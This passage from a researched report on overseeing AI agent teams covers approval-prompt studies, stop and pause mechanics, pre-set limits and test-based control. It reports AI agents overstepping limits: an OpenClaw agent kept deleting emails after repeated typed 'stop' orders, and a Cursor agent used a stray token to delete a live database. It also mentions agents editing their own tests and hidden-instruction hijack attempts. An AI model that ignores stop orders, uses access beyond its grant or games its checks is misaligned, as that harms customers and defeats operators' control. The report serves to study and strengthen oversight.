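Anthropic published an experiment to support the August change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

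The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so they did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest.

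If a person could overrule every block and behaved as these testers did, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would still have run. A warning from the classifier would presumably make people more careful, but more than half of the developers in the earlier sabotage experiment accepted malicious code despite a warning.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. An operator with five agents that each ask a question every five minutes would reach 50 prompts in 50 minutes.

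This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who were still fresh approved about five in six dangerous commands. More breaks might have restored the 17% catch rate but wouldn't have raised it further. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

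### Why 13.6% may not describe an operator

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. They may also have assumed, correctly, that a study wouldn't let them break anything. A shop owner who sees a command that would wipe the customer database has much more reason to stop. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than a developer at home late in the evening with nobody watching.

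The study tested only one type of decision, whether to allow a clearly dangerous command, so it provides little evidence about judging a hire, a price or an email to customers. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of false blocks from March makes it unlikely that auto mode did this, but that figure comes from different data and an earlier version.

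Anthropic published the results in the article announcing the new default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. The gap is so large that none of these objections is likely to reverse it for this kind of prompt, but they are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate for every operator.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI agent security, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch its test files with a package that secretly steals data. A person who saw the command would probably approve it too.

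### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All of them came from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data, and its safety systems had already flagged them for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm, defined as damage at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

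These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 63 in each contain severe harm. If the systems flag all 63 in each mode, plus 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless automatic ones, the rates are 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

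Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic's manual recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to reach a live system, so some of the difference may come from the work people did in each mode. The comparison suggests that auto mode wasn't causing many serious accidents, but it can't show that switching modes would cut an operator's risk by more than half.

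Anthropic's outside tests mostly concern deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But with auto mode's checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. Apollo Research tested the classifier with harder, artificial attacks, and it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

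### What independent studies add

No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment with the planted command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not cover file edits.

The closest comparison involving people is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of approval prompt. The most detailed kind described the request's combined effect in one sentence, for instance that report.csv was built from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether the user had allowed that.

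| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Even with a short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that half of their requests were harmful, so they soon had cause to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to what an operator sees in a normal day.

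The table suggests that people approve harmful requests partly because of what the approval prompt shows them. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. It is uncertain whether also stating the combined effect helped, because the adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Stating the effect made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each display.

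Better prompts take more time and lead people to block some legitimate work. With the most detailed display, people refused 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 8% for the short description. If only one request in 100 is harmful, an operator who behaved like this would refuse about 18 harmless requests for every harmful one they refused. Most people would probably become less strict long before they had refused that many.

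*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, so it may have improved. But the submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. If habit is part of the explanation, it affects reviews of whole pieces of work as well as quick prompts.

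Human supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues had people watch agents use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Supervised agents avoided more of the traps, but the watchers' attention narrowed and their mental load rose. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested 303 people with agents that had been turned against their users, and concluded that a good warning interrupts the work and takes little effort to verify. An operator can handle only a few such interruptions a day.

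### Which decisions to keep

The evidence favours using a classifier for routine checks for obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the operator needs a way to pick out those changes without seeing everything else.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common solution in which rules always block some actions and always allow others, and a person decides the rest. Developers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo the damage. In Claude Code, an operator can add an "ask" rule for a particular tool, which triggers an approval prompt even in auto mode. The web shop's operator could leave test runs to the classifier but require approval for every refund and email to customers.

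The operator may also know something about these decisions that the classifier doesn't. The shop's operator knows that no lawyer has read the apology. If the lead agent dropped that ban when it wrote the email agent's task, the classifier checking the email agent has no record of it. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this advantage, because the testers had no customers, lawyers or plans of their own. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know not only whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched what they had asked for and whether they could undo it.

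Fewer requests leave more time for each. At 16 seconds per prompt, 200 prompts take about 53 minutes. In the same time, an operator could spend nearly 11 minutes on each of five plans, long enough to open the sources and look for what is missing. But wrongly approving a plan does more damage, because every agent below builds on it. Revisions also take time. If each new version had the same 39% chance of rejection, a plan would need 1.6 rounds on average.

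More time doesn't guarantee an independent decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic task with Claude Code, which was to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts made four choices that had no single right answer. One, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this.

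The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant, but by then the earlier choices had shaped the analysis. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

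Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But an operator who reviews a strategy is in a similar position. A 39% rejection rate shows that people push back on plans, but they may object only to points the plan makes visible. If the chief executive agent has decided to measure success by sales rather than profit, the operator may argue about the tasks and never notice that decision. Turner suggests instructing the agent to state such choices and explain why a competent person might choose differently. In Paperclip, the operator can request a revision of the strategy that does this.

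Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agents will follow it, and Reddit users have complained of agents quietly departing from agreed plans. A second approval request just before the risky step partly addresses this problem. On Monday, the shop's operator could approve the plan to apologize, and on Tuesday the email could still wait for approval, with its final wording and the number of recipients on the screen. If the shop has sold 12 lamps and the email is addressed to 400 people, the operator can see the mistake and stop it.

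## Pausing, stopping and undoing

If the shop's operator approves the apology without noticing that it will go to 400 people, stopping the email agent can still limit the damage. Suppose the agent sends the messages one at a time and has reached the 60th when a customer phones and the operator clicks "pause". Whether the 61st email goes out depends on what that button does, and the labels don't always make this clear. In the workspace software Notion, "disabled" can mean that someone has turned off a running agent or that the agent is paused, according to Notion's *update agent status*.

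### What a stop button does

The mildest kind of stop lets the agent finish what it is doing. According to Paperclip's *Agent Commands*, a paused agent "stops being woken for new work". Paperclip's explanation of heartbeats says that a pause takes effect before the next heartbeat, not in the middle of the current one. If so, the email agent could send all 400 messages before it paused. But Paperclip's product page *Human control at agent speed* advertises pausing "anything mid-flight". An operator can check which description is right by pausing an agent during a harmless task.

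The operator can interrupt a working agent by cancelling its heartbeat. If the agent is a program that Paperclip started, Paperclip signals the program to close, waits for a set time (15 seconds in the manual's example) and then kills it. The email agent, sending one email every ten seconds, could send one or two more during that wait. The manual describes this sequence only for programs that Paperclip starts, so an agent that it wakes on a remote server with a single web request may keep running until someone stops it there. Cancelling also doesn't prevent the next heartbeat. A new comment could wake the email agent a minute later, so pausing the agent before cancelling is safer.

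Terminating an agent in Paperclip is permanent. Paperclip keeps the agent's record but revokes all its Paperclip keys and does not allow it to be resumed. Deleting an agent also removes its runs and sessions, so it is a poor choice in an emergency because the operator loses the evidence of what the agent did.

The operator can also withdraw an agent's credentials. Revoking its Paperclip key stops it from using that key to read tasks or post comments, but it may still hold keys to other services, such as the email service or the payment provider. Paperclip lets a running agent read the secrets it has access to in plain text, so an agent that has already copied a key can keep using it after the operator removes it from Paperclip. To prevent this, the operator has to revoke the key with the company that issued it.

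Replacing a key may not lock an agent out. According to Paperclip's *Secrets*, the operator can change a stored key without changing how agents refer to it. This is convenient for routine security, but an agent that still has access could pick up the new key.

Revoking the model provider's API key is a crude way to stop several agents at once, since an agent that can't reach its model can't choose its next step. It won't stop agents that use a different key or a login session. Some of Paperclip's adapters accept a login session instead of a key, according to Paperclip's *rotate provider api key*.

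The table follows Paperclip's documentation where it covers the point. The operator should test the entries that say "may" before relying on them.

| What the operator does | Work in progress | Waiting tasks | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent | May continue until the heartbeat ends | Stay with the paused agent | Keep working |
| Cancels its heartbeat | Stops, but completed steps remain | Stay with the agent, which can wake again | Keep working |
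| Terminates the agent | May need a separate cancellation | Need a new agent | Keep working |
| Revokes a key | Fails at the next step that needs the key | Stay with the agent | Fail too if they use the same key |
| Pauses the whole company | May continue until each heartbeat ends | Wait | Start nothing new |

Pausing the marketing manager agent doesn't pause the email agent below it. Killing a program normally ends the helper agents running inside it, but not agents with their own sessions or servers. Stopping an agent can also leave its tasks stuck. In a February 2026 version of Paperclip's specification, *SPEC-implementation.md*, the software never reassigns them by itself.

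None of these ways of stopping an agent recalls messages it has already sent. Paperclip's *Run (Heartbeat) Commands* warns that cancelling leaves every comment and completed operation in place. Another agent can still read a cancelled agent's comment and act on it, and a request that has already reached a bank will go through even if the agent that sent it no longer exists.

### Where the time goes

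Stop delay has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, and waiting for the stop to take effect. Suppose 20 agents start applying a wrong discount to the shop's orders, and each takes six actions a minute. Together they take 120 actions a minute, so they take 660 during a stop delay of five and a half minutes. The table shows one plausible way to divide that delay among the four parts.

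| Part of the stop delay | Time | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 minutes | 360 |
| Understanding | 1 minute 30 seconds | 180 |
| Deciding | 45 seconds | 90 |
| Taking effect | 15 seconds | 30 |

In this example, an instant stop button would prevent only 30 actions. Halving the time it takes to notice a problem would prevent 180. The operator could prevent 270 without any new technology by stopping the team as soon as something looks wrong and investigating afterwards.

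Stopping first wastes working time, because most alerts are false. In the earlier monitoring example, only one alert in 112 was about a harmful step. If the operator stopped the whole team for ten minutes after every alert, the team would lose almost 19 hours for each real problem. If the operator stopped only the agent concerned, the team would lose a twentieth as much working time. Stopping the whole team makes more sense when the alert concerns payments or deletions, or when several agents make the same mistake.

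If the operator mistakenly uses a pause button that lets current heartbeats finish, and those heartbeats have an average of four minutes left, the agents take another 480 actions after the click. Waiting for the heartbeats to finish would then be the longest part of the delay.

Understanding can also take much longer than 90 seconds. In the OpenAI case described earlier, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours. A rule letting the reviewer pause the run before finishing the review would have helped OpenAI most.

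### The agent that ignored "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting emails anyway. Yue explained in posts reproduced by Willison (2026) that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction.

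Yue's screenshot shows her trying to stop the agent by message. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on.

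IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer. The agent admitted the violation and promised not to repeat it, but it could lose that promise in the next compaction.

Compaction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it kept going after Yue told it to stop. OpenClaw may have held her messages back until the agent finished its loop, or the agent may have read them and carried on. In either case, a typed "stop" works only if the agent reads and obeys it, while killing the process works whatever the model does. Yue had decided to stop the agent by 6:01, so nearly all the delay after that came from getting it to stop. If she had been able to kill the process remotely, she wouldn't have had to run to the computer.

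The damage may have been limited. The agent's notes mention moving emails to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

If five agents had been cleaning five inboxes from different machines, Yue would have had to find and stop each one. A lead agent might also have given a stopped worker's inbox to another agent. Paperclip advertises automatic restarts after temporary failures, and it could treat a process killed by hand as one. The operator of a team therefore has to stop the software that assigns work and restarts agents, as well as the agents themselves.

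### Do experienced users stop agents more often?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

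Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and the pattern is good evidence that some people who approve actions automatically still pay attention.

Interrupting more often is weak evidence of better oversight, because Anthropic counted interruptions but not the turns that needed one. An operator who interrupts nine turns in 100 may have caught nine serious mistakes or stopped nine agents that were only slow. The reasons for interrupting suggest a mixture. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and users already had enough help to continue by themselves in another 7%.

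The experienced users were heavy users who may also have been more confident programmers from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards manual approval.

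Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that oversight got worse, because the staff may have had less to correct. A better measure of oversight would be the share of harmful actions that users stopped in time.

Anthropic also found that on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When an agent stops itself, nobody has to notice the problem first. But only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

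The figures for automatic approval are out of date as a measure of trust because auto mode is now the default on most plans, so many people use it without having chosen to. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published newer interruption rates. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, which run to April 2026, it studied instead whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

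### What an undo can restore

Stopping the discount agents prevents further mistakes but doesn't undo the 660 actions they have already taken. If an agent edited files under version control, a system that stores every saved version, the operator can restore the earlier text. If it changed a database, the operator can restore a backup, but this also removes legitimate changes made since the backup. Paperclip can return an agent to an earlier configuration, but this doesn't undo the work the agent has done.

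Other actions leave nothing to restore. The shop can send a correction to the 60 customers who received the apology, but it can't make them forget the first email. A refund can return a mistaken payment, but it is a new transaction, and the recipient may refuse to make it. The operator can change a password that an agent has leaked, but if the agent leaks customers' addresses, nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

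In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 660 actions would be irreversible. Almost half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, so a team that writes to customers would have many more. Claude also classified each call from its context, which may not show whether deleted data has a backup.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

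Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched login details and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

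The agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the storage volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. This erased the live database and its backups.

Crane was at his computer at the time. He told Aquino (2026) in an August interview, reported in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he watched it happen and only then got texts that systems were going down. Reacting faster would hardly have helped, because a single request did all the damage and killing the agent after it sent that request wouldn't have cancelled the deletion.

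Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

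When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession. The reply confirms that the rules were in the agent's context when it answered, but does not establish why the agent broke them.

Crane published his account before Railway recovered the database. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all the data back. Tom's Hardware reported the same. Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab also disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process made it easiest to create one with too much access.

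The two accounts agree that Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but no time to undo one made by a program that sent the same command directly. Railway's staff already knew about this difference, which an employee had explained in *Postgress volume lost* after a customer lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands too.

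A 48-hour delay can end before the operator notices a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 pm on Friday and the operator notices at 9 am on Monday, 64 hours have passed. The delay also applies only to deleting a volume, not to deleting data inside it. When another customer accidentally deleted tables from a live database, a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* said this was a very different case from PocketOS's. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer found a deleted volume before its deadline and attached it to a service, but still couldn't read the data. An operator should practise restoring data before an emergency.

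### When only part of the team stops

A team of agents could have made the PocketOS recovery harder, even if each agent had acted reasonably on the data it could see. After Crane restored the old backup, the payment service Stripe continued to bill newer customers who were missing from PocketOS's database. A billing agent might have kept charging those customers while a support agent told them they had no account. An agent responsible for keeping the site online might have created an empty database and started taking new bookings, which someone would later have had to merge with the recovered ones.

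Stopping a single agent can cause similar trouble. Suppose an agent at the web shop is moving 400 orders from an old list to a new one, and the operator stops it after 250. A shipping agent that reads only the new list will ship those 250 orders and miss the other 150. To reach the safe state that the AI Act requires, the operator would have to stop the shipping agent too, or let the first agent finish if the move itself is harmless.

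Software can make an interruption safer by giving the agent's program time to clean up. *A remote control for your agents*, from Restate, which sells such software, describes a cancellation signal that lets the program run steps to compensate for unfinished work. The shop's program could use it to move the 250 orders back to the old list. A forced kill stops the program without letting it clean up, so the operator should use one only when the agent doesn't respond to the signal or when every extra second does harm.

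Before restarting the team, the operator has to find out what the stopped agents left behind. Paperclip can list the tasks that a cancelled heartbeat created, commented on or completed, but the operator also has to check the payment provider, the sent-mail folder and any other outside service the agents used. The shipping agent should be among the last to resume, after the operator has compared the two order lists and corrected any tasks that depend on them.

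## Limits set before the work starts

A token without permission to delete storage would have saved PocketOS's database, but a faster reaction couldn't have. Such a limit works even while the operator is asleep or busy with another agent, because a service, an operating system or a testing program enforces it. However, it prevents only mistakes that someone anticipated. The table compares five common limits.

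| Limit | What enforces it | What it can't prevent | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | The service that receives the agent's request | Bad use of a power the agent is meant to have | The key allows more than its owner thinks, or the agent finds another key |
| Isolated workspace | The operating system and network settings | Damage inside the workspace, and faults in the work that leaves it | Someone leaves a connection open, or an agent finds one |
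| Spending cap | The software that starts the agents, or the supplier that bills for them | Cheap actions that do expensive damage | Costs arrive late or nobody records them |
| Limit on new agents | The software that starts the agents | Harm by the agents already at work | An agent starts helpers through another program |
| Automatic tests | The system that accepts or refuses finished work | Faults that no test looks for | The tests are wrong, or the agent can change them |

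### Credentials and workspaces

Suppose the payment provider issues the web shop's support agent a key that permits only refunds of up to $50. If the agent requests a $500 refund, the provider refuses it, regardless of the agent's reasoning about its authority. The key would still allow 400 refunds of $50, or $20,000 in total, so the operator also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

Agents can also combine the access their keys give them. A support agent that can read customers' addresses but can't send email may pass the addresses to an agent that can. The operator therefore has to check each key and also work out what the whole team could do with all of them.

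An isolated workspace is often a container, an environment where a program can reach only the files and network connections its owner has given it. An agent that deletes everything in its container destroys only its own copy of the project. The protection ends when the work leaves the container. If an agent builds a faulty checkout page in isolation and the operator publishes it, the fault will affect customers.

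Isolation often fails because of a mistake in the settings. In Anthropic's security tests, for example, agents had internet access when they were supposed to have none. Before the agents start, an operator can check for such mistakes by trying to open a public web page and a private file from inside the container; both attempts should fail.

### When a spending cap is not enough

A Paperclip budget can cover one agent, one project or the whole company for a month. According to Paperclip's *Require board approval before an agent spends money*, the software warns at 80% of the budget. At 100% it pauses everything the budget covers, so no new heartbeats start until the operator decides how to proceed.

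How much time the warning gives depends on how fast the team is spending. With a monthly budget of $300, the warning comes at $240. A team that normally spends $10 a day then has six days left, but one caught in a loop that costs $60 an hour has one hour. If the loop starts on the first of the month, it can use up the whole month's budget in five hours before the cap stops it.

Paperclip calls its caps reactive because they act only after the agents have spent the money. The final bill can therefore exceed the cap. If the total is $299 while ten agents are each partway through a $3 heartbeat, and the software counts the cost only when a heartbeat ends, the month's total will reach $329.

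A cap is also the wrong tool for a single purchase that the operator would have refused. Paperclip's example is a $40-a-month subscription, which may be far too small to trigger the cap. For such cases, Paperclip recommends an approval gate that the agent itself opens. In the sample rule, the agent must stop and ask before any of the following:

- a one-time purchase of $25 or more;
- any new subscription, whatever it costs;
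- a switch to a model that costs more than twice as much per token;
- a payment to a supplier that isn't on the approved list.

Paperclip doesn't enforce this rule, because the software can't detect that an agent is about to spend money. The rule is only a passage in the agent's instructions, and Paperclip warns that an agent imported from another company, or a model that ignores its instructions, can bypass it.

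It recommends using both the gate and the cap, arguing that the cap catches whatever slips past the gate. But the cap may miss some spending, because Paperclip's totals include only the costs reported to it, and a subscription charged to the company's bank card may never be reported. A limit on the card itself would be a better backstop, because every card charge goes through the bank.

### Limits on creating new agents

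An agent that can create other agents can multiply a mistake. If a lead agent creates five workers, each of those creates five more, and each of those does the same, the lead agent has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents below it. Claude Code prevents this by not letting teammates create teammates, but the lead agent can still create too many workers itself. In Paperclip, a company's settings can require the operator to approve each new hire.

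A budget for each agent doesn't limit the total if the number of agents can grow. Twenty agents with $50 each can spend $1,000, unless the company as a whole has a lower cap.

The software also counts only the agents it starts. An agent that can run commands and has a model supplier's API key could write a script that calls the model a thousand times, and none of those calls would appear on the organization chart. The operator can close this gap by denying the agent access to the key or by having the supplier cap spending on it.

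### What developers set up in advance

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. They found four forms of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result.

The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable. One developer tried redirecting an agent, but it didn't get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

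Many operators put their effort into setting limits before the agent started work. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another settled the product requirements, the technical specification and a full task list before the agent wrote any code. A third, when the agent kept misunderstanding what was wanted during planning, wrote the central piece of code by hand and gave it to the agent as an example to follow. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what the agent did anyway.

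Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that ended quickly and were easy to review. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now often work alone for much longer. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The study is good evidence that setting limits and planning are part of oversight, but it can't show that they are enough for a team of agents that runs overnight.

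### Why passing tests can mislead

When reviewing the results, the developers in these interviews often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One correctly argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted, but that is hard to guarantee.

Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders over $50. The operator means the price after any discount, but the agent assumes the price before it. The agent writes both the code and the tests on that assumption, so the tests all pass. A customer with a $55 order and a 10% discount then pays $49.50 and gets free delivery that the operator never meant to offer. More tests by the same agent probably wouldn't help. A single example from the operator, with the right answer worked out by hand, would expose the mistake.

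Tests can also mislead when they are correct but incomplete. A test that the checkout page loads doesn't show whether it loads for a thousand customers at once or keeps their card numbers private. An agent that has to pass a fixed set of tests may write code that handles those cases and little else. Operators can make this harder by hiding some tests from agents and preventing them from editing the rest.

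### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Tests were the main control in an experiment that Anthropic published in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

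The agents had no lead agent and no human partner. Each worked in its own container without internet access, and a loop started a new session whenever it finished one. To claim a task, an agent saved a small file with the task's name in the shared project. Carlini had switched off permission prompts, so he relied on the containers to limit any damage. One agent accidentally killed its own loop, which ended only that agent's work.

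Carlini couldn't have read all 140 million tokens the agents generated. At the reading speed used earlier, that would take about 7,300 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. He set the goal, decided some of the design and gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. He put most of his effort into the tests, watching for mistakes the agents were making and writing new tests to catch them.

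Carlini had to repair the tests repeatedly. Late in the project, the agents often broke an old feature while adding a new one, so he added a system that checked each change against existing code. When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had a program compile most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the fault wasn't in those files. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

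To keep agents from spending hours on testing, Carlini let them run a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different selection for each agent. Such a sample can miss failures. If a change breaks a single test, one agent's 10% selection has a 10% chance of including that test, and all 16 agents' selections together have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. With 1% selections, the combined chance is about 15%. These quick tests are useful during the work but can't replace a full run before anyone accepts the result.

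The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all its optimizations switched off. It also called GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, warns that when tests pass, people can easily assume the agents have finished, although they seldom have.

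An expert can judge some of what the tests leave out. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code.

### 950 agents and an unknown enzyme

A search through DNA has nothing like GCC to check the answer against. In September 2026, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unfamiliar enzymes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that they found one with features resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).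 Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes the decisive clue, a pattern of repeats in the DNA that one agent spotted by eye.

Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in a dispute with Anthropic over credit for the finding, thinks people probably guided the search more than that. If so, the search is weaker evidence that agents can choose well without experts.

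Biologists can quickly check whether the DNA sequence is in the database and look for the repeats. No one yet knows what the enzyme does, and finding out requires laboratory experiments, which are far slower than the agents' work. Anthropic has set up its own laboratory for these experiments.

The candidates that the agents discarded are harder to check. The 20 that remain may all be worth studying, but a scientist can't tell from them whether the agents discarded something better. The scientist could also read a random sample of the discarded ones. If 1% of them deserved a second look, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. This would take much less of the scientist's time than reading all 3,480.

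### 10,000 agents and a proof

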